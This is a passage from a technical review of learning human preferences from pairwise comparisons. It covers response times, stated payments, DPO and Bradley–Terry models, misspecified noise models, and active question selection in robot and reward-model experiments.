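When the utility gap between two options grows from 2 to 4, the rate of choosing the better option rises by less than two percentage points, but the average response time halves. The number of answers needed grows exponentially with the gap when the learner uses only choices, and roughly in proportion to the gap when it also uses response times.

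Response times can also show which option a person prefers even when the learner knows very little about their errors. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) points out that choice rates can't do this without assumptions about the noise. Suppose A seems better than B by 0.1 on six days out of ten and worse by 0.3 on the other four. The person picks A 60% of the time, but B is better by 0.06 on average. A learner that assumes symmetric noise would recommend A.

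The times give a warning, because the person picks B quickly on the days when it seems much better. If p is the share of choices that go to A, the learner can conclude that A is at least as good as B when

F_B(t) ≤ p / (1 − p) × F_A(t) for every time t,

where F_A(t) and F_B(t) are the shares of A choices and B choices made within time t. In other words, whatever time limit the learner sets, the person must have picked A within it at least as often as B. In the example, all the quick choices are for B, so the condition fails and the learner draws no conclusion. The argument needs no particular noise distribution, only that larger felt gaps lead to faster choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the condition recovers every preference correctly if the data come from a model with symmetric noise or from a standard drift-diffusion model.

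If the noise is symmetric, response times can also be used to infer the order of two options the person has never compared. Suppose they pick Z over X 80% of the time. They feel that X is better in the other 20% of cases, so by symmetry the felt gap in favour of Z is more than twice its true value in another 20%. Those cases are the fastest quarter of the choices for Z, so the 25th percentile of the times for those choices corresponds to a felt gap of exactly twice the true one. If the person picks Z over Y 60% of the time, the matching percentile is the 67th. If the time at the 25th percentile for X is longer than the time at the 67th percentile for Y, then X is closer to Z in utility and therefore better than Y. Comparing average times instead would not be valid.

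*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) brought the drift-diffusion model into active learning with linear utilities. Sawarni and colleagues report that adding times made this kind of learning substantially more efficient than using choices alone. Their own method works with passive data and also with neural networks. Such data usually contain one answer per pair, so the learner can't average the times for each pair and has to predict them, and errors in these predictions would distort the estimated utilities. To prevent this, the learner fits a rough utility function to the choices, predicts the average times from it, and then fits the final function by minimising the average of

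(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²,

where Y is the answer, T the observed time, t the predicted average time, r₀ the rough estimate of the gap and r the final one. The middle term cancels the direct effect of small errors in t and r₀. In experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including an image task, this consistently beat learning from choices alone.

The observed time also includes reading the question and clicking. If the true gap is 4 and the learner mistakes an extra 0.3 of reading time for deliberation, dividing the average answer by the average time gives an estimate of only 1.8. Sawarni and colleagues state that their method is much less sensitive to such mistakes. For chatbot answers, though, reading time can vary with the text, and a varies between people because some are more cautious than others.

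For the flats at β = 10, the table shows how much information one answer in each format gives about the utility gap, as a multiple of what a plain choice gives. The person says "about equal" when the felt gap is below 0.1 and "much better" when it is above 0.1. The learner knows the response model exactly.

| Answer | A and B (gap 0.05) | A and C (gap 0.34) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 1 | 1 |
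| Choice or "about equal" | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| "Slightly better" or "much better" | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Choice and response time | 1.04 | 4.4 |

None of the formats adds much information when the two options are nearly tied. They help most when one option is much better than the other, which is when the choice alone is least informative.

### How much would you pay?

Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much better one chatbot answer was than another. For each pair, the labellers stated the most they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one or, in some cases, rated the improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The payments were hypothetical. The labellers made more than 25,000 judgements and reported that each took about 6–10% longer than a plain choice. To make the values comparable across labellers, the researchers divided each labeller's values by their standard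 deviation, which assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall. In a small check, labellers agreed with one another about 67% of the time.

They used the amounts to modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training a language model on choices without a separate reward model. In one experiment, labellers compared two sets of answers to the same three prompts, both prompt by prompt and as a whole. The modified method matched the labeller's overall preference in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. The researchers had tried several designs and expanded the one with promising early results, which may exaggerate the difference.

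In a simulation with exact utility gaps, the modified method achieved 50% more reward than DPO, but no human could supply such precise answers. With the real amounts, it identified the preferred answer 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for DPO, so neither did much better than guessing. When comparisons were weighted by the stated payment, the scores were 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on differences of style, by 66.7% to 55.6%. The amounts seem to have shifted the training towards the mistakes that labellers considered expensive, without making the method more accurate overall.

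### What purely ordinal answers leave out

Whitfill and Slocum give a short proof that no algorithm can always pick the best model from ordinal data. Suppose one model answers a medical prompt better and another answers a prompt about style better. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, but one cares more about medicine and the other about style. They make the same choice in every comparison, so any algorithm picks the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them.

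In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) show how large the loss can be, even when the learner has unlimited error-free comparisons and can choose them as it goes. They describe training as deciding which of a language model's existing strategies to use for each prompt, and assume that the model can't tell some prompts apart. In a version of their example, the model can't distinguish between three prompts, so it has to use the same strategy for all of them.

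| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Strategy C is never the best for any single prompt but has by far the highest total. The standard method of learning from human choices ranks strategies by how many comparisons they win, so it puts A, with four wins, above C, with three. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this penalises careful reasoning, such as checking and revising earlier steps, which may look slightly worse on easy prompts but prevents serious failures on hard ones. They prove that for any algorithm and any starting model, there is some utility function for which the best achievable utility is at least on the order of √m times what the algorithm achieves, where m is the number of strategies. With 100 strategies, that is a factor of about 10, ignoring constants. Full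 rankings of the answers to each prompt don't help.

Both proofs assume error-free answers. If answers follow the logistic model, Whitfill and Slocum's two developers choose at different rates, because the one who cares more about medicine has a larger utility gap on the medical prompt. With unlimited repetition and the same β for every prompt, the learner could tell them apart, so the theorem doesn't rule out learning from noisy choices. Whitfill and Slocum's case against learning from such choices is empirical. They report that the stated amounts don't follow a logistic distribution, but the logistic model describes errors around a given gap, not how gaps vary between pairs. Their example of spelling mistakes and dangerous medical advice is more convincing.

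Zhao and colleagues state that their impossibility result also holds for a Bradley–Terry model with "linear scores". This may mean that the chance of choosing an answer is proportional to its utility, rather than to exp(β × utility). If so, doubling the utilities of all the answers to one prompt would leave every choice rate unchanged, so choices couldn't reveal how much that prompt matters.

The results also depend on comparing answers to one prompt at a time. Asking Whitfill and Slocum's developers which whole model they prefer would distinguish them with a single question, and the answer would be purely ordinal. The three-prompt experiment used this question. But Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a labeller might need weeks to choose between two full chatbots. A quicker question could combine only two prompts, such as whether the person would rather fix the medical error or improve the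 style. Lottery questions similarly make people weigh one gap against another.

### Telling the person what to look at

A learner can also keep the two-option format and tell the person which features to consider. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) develops such a method for robots that have already watched a person demonstrate a task. For example, someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people. The robot uses the demonstrations to identify which features the person taught well and which they neglected, and a language model identifies features that are irrelevant to the task.

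The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero, and treats the weights of the neglected ones as unknown. It then chooses questions by information gain, which favours pairs that differ in the neglected features. It can also ask the person to focus on those features. In that case, the response model multiplies each feature's contribution by its own β, which is zero for every feature the person is supposed to ignore.

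In simulations of two kitchen tasks, the adjusted starting beliefs raised the reward by 13% over standard active learning after five questions. Asking the person to focus helped at first, but when the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, performance peaked early and then declined. The answers showed how the person felt about the neglected feature, but not how to balance it against the others. Similarly, a client who likes light, never errs and is told to consider only light would pick A over B however much light mattered to them.

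In a study with 12 participants, the adjusted beliefs and the instruction to focus each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked best together. The instruction also made the questions easier to answer, although participants didn't significantly prefer having it. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others. This is a new source of error, because the model assumes that people ignore everything else. The study was also easier than real use, because the robot knew which features the demonstrations had neglected, and the participants followed goals set by the researchers instead of their own preferences.

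### Invented options and pools

The mathematically best question may involve options that don't exist or that mean nothing to the person, as in Ge and colleagues' search. Zintgraf and colleagues show people only achievable options, because impossible ones could raise false expectations, bias answers and waste people's time. Their learner also uses two invented options, one with the best possible score on every objective and one with the worst, but never shows them to anyone because how they compare with any real option is already known.

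Most practical systems therefore choose questions from a pool. Merker and colleagues generated 50,000 robot movements in advance for each simulated task and drew pairs from 30,000 of them, which gives about 450 million possible questions. In their user study, participants watched the movements in simulation, because running arbitrary movements on a real robot could be dangerous. Filtering out the unsafe movements would have left only acceptable behaviour to compare, and Merker and colleagues cite evidence that a robot trained on such comparisons overvalues behaviour that people would reject.

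With more features, a pool of the same size is less likely to contain a pair close to the ideal question. The Amsterdam experts chose from 75 traffic settings, which form 2,775 pairs. If the feature differences pointed in random directions, the pair closest to a desired difference would typically be about 1 degree off with three features, but about 30 degrees off with the 11 objectives in that project. A larger pool helps only if it is also varied, which the file of tower flats described earlier was not.

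## When the assumed errors are not the person's errors

A learner usually picks its response model before it receives any answers. If the model is wrong, further answers can reduce the learner's uncertainty about the weights without making its estimates more accurate. The harm depends on how the person's real errors differ from the assumed ones and on how the weights will be used.

### Fitting a logistic curve to someone who never errs

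Suppose a client who never errs picks flat A over flat B ten times out of ten, and the agent fits a logistic model. The probability of these answers depends only on s, the product of β and the utility gap:

(1 / (1 + exp(−s)))¹⁰.

This probability is 4% at s = 1, 62% at s = 3, 94% at s = 5 and 99.95% at s = 10. It keeps rising as s increases, so there is no best estimate of s. The same happens with a dataset of comparisons whenever some set of weights agrees with every comparison, because raising β then makes every answer more probable.

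When a logistic model is fitted to answers that contain no errors, it still recovers the ranking, since the fitted weights agree with the answers. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* relies on this when it fits such a model to noise-free answers from simulated people. But the sizes of the gaps between the fitted utilities are meaningless, because they depend on when the software stops or how heavily it penalises large weights.

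Fixing β in advance replaces this problem with another. If the agent sets β to 10 and requires the weights to add up to 1, the choice of A over B is most probable when all the weight is on light, because the gap is then 0.5 instead of 0.05. The agent therefore concludes that the client cares about nothing but light, although the client has revealed only a preference for A over B.

DPO, which trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model, has the same problem. It treats the utility of an answer y as τ × log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives that answer, π₀(y) is the probability before training, and τ sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers. If people prefer the first answer 90% of the time, the fully trained model gives it 90% of the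 time at τ = 1 and 55% at τ = 10. If people always prefer it, the fully trained model always gives it, whatever τ is. Preference datasets usually contain one comparison per pair, so nearly every pair looks unanimous. A model flexible enough to fit each pair separately can therefore learn to always give the chosen answer over the rejected one, even when people do err.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, cite Azar and co-authors (2023) among the critics who ask whether the model suits data with such hard boundaries. One remedy is a squared loss with a finite target, such as

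(h − 1/(2τ))²,

where h is the change in the log-odds of the preferred answer over the other one. With unanimous preferences, the model then gives the first answer 62% of the time at τ = 1 and 51% at τ = 10, so τ works again. The developer picks the target, however, so the result still doesn't measure how much better the first answer is.

### Taking mistakes at face value

A learner can also wrongly assume that the client never makes mistakes, as minimax regret does, and a single wrong answer can then rule out the true weights. If one answer in ten is wrong, a set of 20 answers has an 88% chance of containing at least one mistake.

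In a varied file, a mistake may be detectable. Suppose the client compares flats that each have full marks on one feature and none on the others. They pick light over quiet and quiet over closeness, as their weights imply, but then mistakenly pick closeness over light. No weights fit all three answers, so the version space is empty. The agent can tell that something is wrong, but not which answer is mistaken.

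A learner that chooses its questions may get no such warning, as can happen with minimax regret. Suppose it first asks about closeness and light, and the client makes the same mistake of picking closeness. It then asks about light and quiet, and the client picks light. The learner deduces from these answers that closeness matters more than quiet, so it has no reason to ask about that pair. Asking would have exposed the mistake, because the client would have picked quiet.

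### Misreading the size of a gap

This example uses the same three options, with utilities of 0, 1 and 3, and a learner that always assumes the logistic model with β = 1. The table shows the utility gaps the learner infers from unlimited answers when the person doesn't follow that model.

| How the person really answers | Gap between 0 and 1 | Gap between 1 and 3 | Gap between 0 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
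| β = 1, as assumed | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| β = 2 throughout | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| β = 0.5, but only when comparing 1 and 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| β is 0.5 half the time and 2 half the time | 1.11 | 1.79 | 2.28 |
| β = 1, with one answer in ten random | 0.89 | 1.68 | 2.28 |

If β is wrong by the same factor everywhere, all the inferred utility gaps grow or shrink by the same factor. This doesn't change any ranking or any decision between gambles.

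A β that differs between questions does more damage. The third row might describe two long texts that the person skims. The learner mistakes the difficulty of comparing them for a small difference in utility, and if it never compares the first and third options directly, it infers utilities of 0, 1 and 2 instead of 0, 1 and 3. If the person can choose between the middle option for certain and a gamble with a 45% chance of the best option and a 55% chance of the worst, they should gamble, because 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 is more than 1. The learner calculates 0.45 × 2 = 0.90 and advises against the gamble.

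Random answers mostly distort large utility gaps. If one answer in ten is random, a person picks even a much better option at most 95% of the time, so the learner never infers a gap above 2.94, however large the true gap is.

Even a uniformly wrong β leads to wrong weights once something else fixes the scale. In the earlier example, the scale was fixed because the weights add up to 1, and the agent worked out the weight on quiet from how often the client picked B over C. The true weight is 0.3 and the true β is 10, but an agent who assumes a β of 8 gets a weight of 0.54, and one who assumes 12 gets 0.14.

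Probabilities fix the scale in a similar way. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2026), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, infer an expert's beliefs from comparisons by treating utility as the logarithm of the probability density that the expert assigns to each value. Their formula includes the expert's noise level, 1/β. If the learner assumes four times the actual noise, the log density it infers is four times too steep. A bell curve is then half as wide as it should be, which makes the expert look twice as certain as they are.

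### How far a slightly wrong model can lead

No response model is exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred weights. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for demonstrations, where the learner infers a reward function from watching a person act. It measures the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

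The first result applies when actions are continuous. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible human who differs arbitrarily little from the model, yet for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. In the proof, this human deviates from the model only at the exact actions in the data. In one example, the person overrates a tiny range of actions by a factor of a billion, but only if their reward parameter is below 0.001. The range is so narrow that their overall behaviour hardly changes, but it contains the one action the learner observed.

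Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, and prove a second result that excludes them. If the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least c as the reward parameters change, then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

More accurate models of people then guarantee more accurate inferred rewards. The same argument applies to comparisons. For the options at 0 and 3, with one answer in ten random and a learner that assumes purely logistic errors, the divergence is 0.018. Since c is 0.045 for gaps of up to 3, the squared error can be at most 0.79. The actual squared error is (3 − 2.28)² = 0.52. If the learner allowed for gaps of up to 6, c would fall to 0.0025 and the bound would be 18 times larger, so it is of little use when one option is far better than the other.

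Hong and colleagues gave simulated people false beliefs about how their actions worked, or made them short-sighted. They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game and trained a program to imitate them. They then moved the learner's model of the players step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved, with no sudden failures. In each of these tests the unknown reward was a single number, so there were fewer ways to get it wrong than with a list of weights.

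Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that departures from rational behaviour can help a learner that models them correctly. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and logistic noise, in small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. With enough data, every kind except one based on prospect theory had some setting that revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly under all four, so observing them removed 0.3% of the learner's uncertainty. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and observing them removed 50%.

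A learner can infer a reward from behaviour only if the behaviour changes when the reward changes, which is also why logistic answers were more informative than noise-free ones. Chan and colleagues prove that logistic noise can reveal everything about the reward in cases where rational behaviour reveals nothing, though their proof assumes the learner knows the exact choice probabilities rather than seeing a limited number of choices.

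The benefit can disappear if the learner gets the irrationality wrong. A learner that assumed logistic noise when people had other biases could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. For example, if a short-sighted person walks past a large reward because they didn't look far enough ahead, the learner concludes that they don't want it. Assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength was often still much better than assuming logistic noise. The study used only simulated people, so it doesn't show which biases matter most in practice.

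### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare two clips of behaviour by the total reward in each. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people compare them by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. When actions have certain outcomes,

regret = V(start) − (total reward in the clip + V(end)),

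where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given position.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 for every step and is five steps from its destination, so V(start) is −5. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the destination, and another shows it taking two steps away. The total reward is −2 in both, so the usual model predicts an even split. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second, so at β = 1 the regret model predicts that 98% of people prefer the first. A learner that assumed people compare total reward could fit these answers only by giving steps towards the destination a higher reward than steps away.

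The researchers taught people a delivery game with known rewards, presented as sums of money, and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. They scored each model by the probability it gave to answers it had not been fitted to. The geometric mean of these probabilities was 50% for guessing, 54% for the total-reward model and 57% for the regret model. Even among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more. With between 18 and 90 comparisons, learning with the regret model produced near-optimal behaviour more often than learning with the total-reward model, but with 180 or more, both always did.

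The test gave the total-reward model an advantage, because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons purely to help it. Without that batch, it produced worse behaviour than random driving. Still, 57% is not far above guessing, so regret leaves much of what people did unexplained.

The paper also analyses noise-free answers because they are the limiting case of both models as the reward scale diverges. Multiplying all the rewards by a large number pushes logistic choice rates towards 0% and 100%. In this limit, comparisons by total reward may not identify the best behaviour, but comparisons by regret still do, because only optimal clips have zero regret.

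One problem with using total reward occurs whether or not the answers are noisy. Adding 2 to the reward for every step makes the van gain 1 per step instead of losing 1. This doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but it makes never arriving the best plan.

The regret model is accurate only if people recognise good decisions and ignore luck. If someone prefers a clip because a reckless gamble happened to succeed, they are judging the outcome, but the regret model will wrongly treat their answer as a judgement of the decision.

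### Preferences that move during questioning

The discussion so far has assumed that the client's weights don't change. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, doubt that weights are this stable for moral questions, such as which of two patients should get a kidney. They cite a study in which people judged such pairs over ten sessions. On certain repeated pairs, 10–18% of answers differed from the answer that person gave most often, and many participants weighted the patients' features differently from one session to the next.

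To test how this affects learning, Keswani and colleagues simulated people with linear utilities and asked each up to 50 questions. They compared learners that used pairs chosen at random, pairs closest to a tie under the learner's current estimate, or pairs chosen by information gain. They then tested the learned weights on 1,000 new comparisons.

In some simulations the weights changed once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. With five features, the learner that used information gain usually recovered and overtook random questioning. With ten features and a later change, both active learners often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse.

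The type of noise mattered too. When the simulated people had fixed weights but misjudged utilities, choosing questions by information gain beat choosing them at random, even at high noise levels. When they drew slightly different weights for every question, the advantage almost disappeared. This may be partly because, with varying weights, exaggerating the difference between two options increases the noise in the utility gap as much as the gap itself, so it doesn't help.

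People can give inconsistent answers even when their preferences are stable. Since 1971, experiments have found that people often choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. Many psychologists take this as evidence that people construct their preferences as they answer. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that stable preferences can produce the same pattern when answers contain errors. Suppose that 80 out of 100 people prefer the safer gamble, that choices reflect a person's preference 90% of the time, and that prices do so 70% of the time. Then 74% choose the safer gamble, but only 62% price it higher.

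The choices were safer than the prices in roughly 70–80% of the 747 experiments. But under the paper's strongest assumptions about noise and differences between people, 80–90% of the experiments were statistically consistent with stable preferences.

A sharper test linked each person's choices to their own valuations. It rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groups of data. Choices were more cautious than valuations in about half of the groups and less cautious in the other half. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that such a rejection can also mean that the assumptions about noise are wrong. A learner that combines choices with stated payments, as Whitfill and Slocum propose, therefore can't assume that both carry the same errors, and it can't correct for the difference with a fixed adjustment.

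### When the wrong model picks the questions

In passive learning, a wrong model distorts only the interpretation of the answers. In active learning it also determines which answers the learner gets.

A learner that assumes no errors, or the same error rate on every question, chooses questions where the two options are nearly tied. If the client's errors are in fact logistic, these are the questions on which that assumption is most wrong. With β = 10, the client answers about a fifth of questions about random pairs of flats wrongly. In the binary search from earlier, the last two questions along each axis have an average error rate of 36%, and every further halving brings it closer to 50%.

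A change in preferences causes a similar problem. After 20 answers, the learner mostly asks about pairs that are nearly tied under the old weights. If quiet suddenly becomes far more important to the client, they pick the quieter flat in most of these pairs. These choices show that quiet now matters more, but not how much more, and the 20 old answers still pull the estimate toward the old weights.

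Missing features and unsuitable utility functions also make it less useful to choose questions actively. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who followed simple if-then rules, or who used information that the learner didn't have. The further these people were from the learner's linear model, the smaller the advantage of active learning. With rule-based people and few features, it did no better than random questioning, or worse. Answers to actively chosen questions are also harder to reuse with a different model, because the questions may leave out comparisons needed to fit it.

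### Checking the response model

Repeating a few questions shows how often the person changes their answer. If every answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the client gives the same answer twice 82% of the time on any pair. Under the logistic model with β = 10, they do so 53% of the time on A and B and 94% on A and C, so repeating one close pair and one lopsided pair can distinguish the two models. Repeating questions after a long gap can also reveal a change in preferences, if early and late answers disagree more often than two late answers do. But repeating questions doesn't reveal a mistake that the person makes every time.

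A learner can also test its predictions on random pairs that it never uses to fit the weights or choose questions. The questions it chose are a poor test because it picked them for being hard to predict. The simulated people answered 1,000 test questions, but a real client might answer 20. If the learner predicts 80% of those 20 answers correctly, the standard error is 9 percentage points, so the test detects only large failures. Scoring the probability that the model gave to each answer, as the delivery-game study did, is more sensitive, because a model can predict the right option and still be far too confident.

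The learner can also use scores of this kind to compare rival response models. Another test checks whether the inferred utility gaps add up, as the logistic model implies. For three options, the gap between the best and the worst should equal the sum of the two gaps between neighbors. In the earlier table, a person who gives one random answer in ten appears to have neighboring gaps of 0.89 and 1.68, which sum to 2.57, but comparing the best and worst options directly gives 2.28. The learner needs about 1,200 answers to each of the three questions for this discrepancy to be twice its standard error.

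No single client will provide that many answers. Pooling answers from many people would supply enough, but people differ in how reliably they choose the option with higher utility, and the row in which β varies shows that this difference alone produces a similar discrepancy. The test can therefore reject the plain logistic model without showing what should replace it.

### How much of the model a learner needs

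Sun and colleagues defend the Bradley–Terry model for training reward models, where each text typically appears in only one comparison. They prove that a neural network fitted with it recovers the true differences in reward as the data grow, if the logistic model is correct and the reward function is smooth enough. Their error bound contains the factor 1/(p(1−p)), where p is roughly the probability of the more likely answer. This factor is 4 when p is 50% and about 100 when p is 99%, so they recommend comparing texts of similar quality.

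They also argue that the model is not necessary. To pick the best of several answers (though not to choose between gambles), a learner needs only their order, and it can use any rule under which people are right more often when the gap in utility is larger. One of their results is that a model that agrees closely enough with people's choices must also get the true order mostly right. But the required agreement is above 85%, and in their own examples people rank between 67% and 84% of pairs correctly, so no model could reach it.

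As an alternative, they suggest a classifier that takes one text at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The predicted log-odds of winning are the text's score. This needs no logistic assumption about pairs, but it needs randomly chosen opponents. If flat A always faces B, it wins 62% of the time at β = 10. If flat C always faces a flat worth 0.2 less, it wins 88% of the time and gets the higher score, although A is much better. An active learner that matches options of similar utility creates this problem for all options, because each then wins about half its comparisons.

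## What experiments with robots and language models show

In theory, choosing which questions to ask can eliminate almost all of the questions otherwise needed or only a small share of them, depending on how the person errs and how varied the comparisons would be without that choice. Experiments can measure this reduction directly, although nearly all of them use simulated people.

Early results were mixed. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on the same answers and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this worked no better than asking about random pairs. One possible reason is that choosing pairs by disagreement, like volume removal, doesn't account for the size of the predicted utility gap, so it can select near-ties that the person would answer almost at random.

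In 2021 the B-Pref benchmark introduced simulated teachers that can make mistakes, skip questions or call two clips equal. Researchers can use them to test a learner against several kinds of imperfect answer, but they still have to specify those imperfections themselves.

### Fitting an assistive robot to its user

Park and Collins (2026) provide the clearest measurement in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. They simulate an assistive robot, such as an exoskeleton, with eight control settings that affect eight outcomes for the user, such as the energy spent on walking. The user tries a new combination of settings and says whether it is better than the previous one. The learner must learn both how the settings affect this user's outcomes and how much the user values each outcome.

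The 30 simulated users have curved utility functions, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Before each comparison, the simulation adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the utility of each option, as in Thurstone's model. The user picks the worse option 24% of the time when the options' true utilities differ by 0.02, 7.9% at 0.04, 0.23% at 0.08 and almost never at 0.16. The table shows how many questions the learner needed to predict 90% of new comparisons correctly, judged by the users' true utilities. The last column uses Park and Collins's estimate of two minutes per question.

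| How the learner chose questions | Questions needed | Saving over random | Time for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 958 | – | 32 hours |
| By information gain | 563 | 41% | 19 hours |
| By the boundary rule | 413 | 57% | 14 hours |

The information-gain rule picks the settings whose predicted outcome would make the most informative comparison. If the prediction is wrong, the user judges a different and perhaps useless pair. The boundary rule accounts for this. It selects 32 combinations of settings that the user might rank either above or below the current one, and calculates how much each possible trial would reduce uncertainty about those 32 comparisons. A trial can score well because it reveals what the robot does to the user, which makes later questions more accurate. Some of the extra saving therefore comes from learning about the robot rather than about preferences, so the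 rule would help less in a case like the letting agent's, where every flat's scores are already known.

Even 413 questions are far too many for most people. That many are needed because the test includes many near-ties, with gaps as small as 0.02. For pairs with a gap of at least 0.08, the boundary rule reached the same accuracy after about 50 questions, or an hour and forty minutes. Whether the other 363 are worth asking depends on how much a user would care about a difference of 0.02.

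Despite the 41% figure, information gain also did not always beat random questions. It did worse on the pairs with the largest gaps. Its advantage shrank as the number of outcomes grew, and with the most outcomes tested it needed more questions than random choice did, while the boundary rule kept its advantage. Park and Collins suggest that, with many outcomes, information gain tends to select questions in areas where the learner has little data and its candidate utility functions disagree only because they are extrapolating.

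### More noise, larger relative savings

Park and Collins also found that more noise in the answers raised the number of questions needed but increased the relative advantage of both active rules over random questions. They attribute the larger advantage to the way information gain separates uncertainty about the person's preferences from randomness in the answers. A learner that picks questions at random will ask about some near-ties, and the answers to these become less useful as noise increases.

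Differences in setup may explain why this result seems to contradict the earlier theory, in which choosing questions helps most when the person never errs. That advantage is largest when the learner must reach very high accuracy and can ask exactly the question it needs. Here the learner stops at 10% error and can predict only roughly what a combination of settings will do, so it may be unable to take full advantage of error-free answers. It can still avoid the worst questions when answers are noisy.

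The finding is also hard to attribute to human error alone, because the simulation includes mistakes in the answers, variation in how the robot carries out its settings (2% of their range), and variation in the measured outcomes (5%). In their discussion of the result, Park and Collins do not say which of the three they varied.

Better predictions did not always lead to better decisions. After 1,000 questions, the boundary rule and information gain led to about equally good final settings when the robot could use any combination. Park and Collins also tested 210 ways of restricting four of the eight settings, as a different device or a safety limit might, without asking any new questions. Under these restrictions, the boundary rule's choices came closest, on average, to the best available.

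Errors also depended on how the learner represented utility. With the boundary rule, a learner that assumed linear utility never got below 10% error, because the users' true utility functions were curved. Leaving out an outcome that users cared about increased errors sharply, while including irrelevant outcomes did only modest harm.

### Neural networks as reward models

To calculate information gain, the learner needs a sample of utility functions that could explain the answers so far. Drawing this sample is manageable for a linear function of a few features but harder for a neural network, which has thousands of weights. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) proposes a method, PreferenceEKF, that works with far fewer numbers.

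The method first trains the network on eight answers and records how the weights change. It then finds the 200 directions that account for most of this change, and from then on adjusts the network only along those directions. It represents uncertainty about the right position along them as a bell curve in 200 dimensions. After each answer, it updates this curve with an extended Kalman filter, which makes the update quick by replacing the curved response model with a straight-line approximation near the current estimate. Recording how the uncertainties about every pair of directions are related takes 40,000 numbers, compared with 25 million for every pair of weights in a network with 5,000 weights.

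Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, including running robots, a robotic hand twirling a pen and a ball moving through a maze. Simulated users compared clips of 50 steps and followed the logistic model with β = 7, which made roughly 5–15% of their answers wrong. After the eight initial answers, each learner received answers to 60 questions from a pool of 150,000. The table compares questions chosen by information gain with random ones for PreferenceEKF and four other ways of representing uncertainty. The score summarises how well the learner predicted held-out answers over all the questioning.

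| Method | Change in score from choosing questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Five separately trained networks | +0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Laplace (a bell curve around the best fit) | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the weights of the last layer only | +0.03 | below 0.001 |

Choosing questions helped most with the five separate networks, the kind of ensemble that Christiano and colleagues used. For PreferenceEKF, the gain was small and not statistically significant. When both methods used chosen questions, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble, so even with random questions it scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble did with chosen ones. In this experiment, learning more from each answer raised the score more than choosing better questions did.

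The benefit of choosing questions also depended on the rule used. When Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with disagreement, or with a rule that picks the question whose answer is least predictable, choosing questions no longer helped the two most accurate methods, PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling. This fits the earlier analysis, in which both rules can waste questions on near-ties.

Zhou and Biyik then used the learned rewards to train agents. The agents performed about equally well whichever method was used, and about as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the true rewards. Differences in how well the methods predicted answers therefore had little effect on the agents' behaviour. The study compared selection rules and ways of representing uncertainty but did not compare noise levels, so it can't show whether choosing questions would have helped more with less reliable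 users.

### Designing the situation

Even a well-chosen pair of options may reveal little if the situation offers no interesting trade-off. A delivery robot can't learn whether someone would accept a longer route to avoid grass if there is no grass on the map. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) describes a method, CRED, that changes the map as well as the routes.

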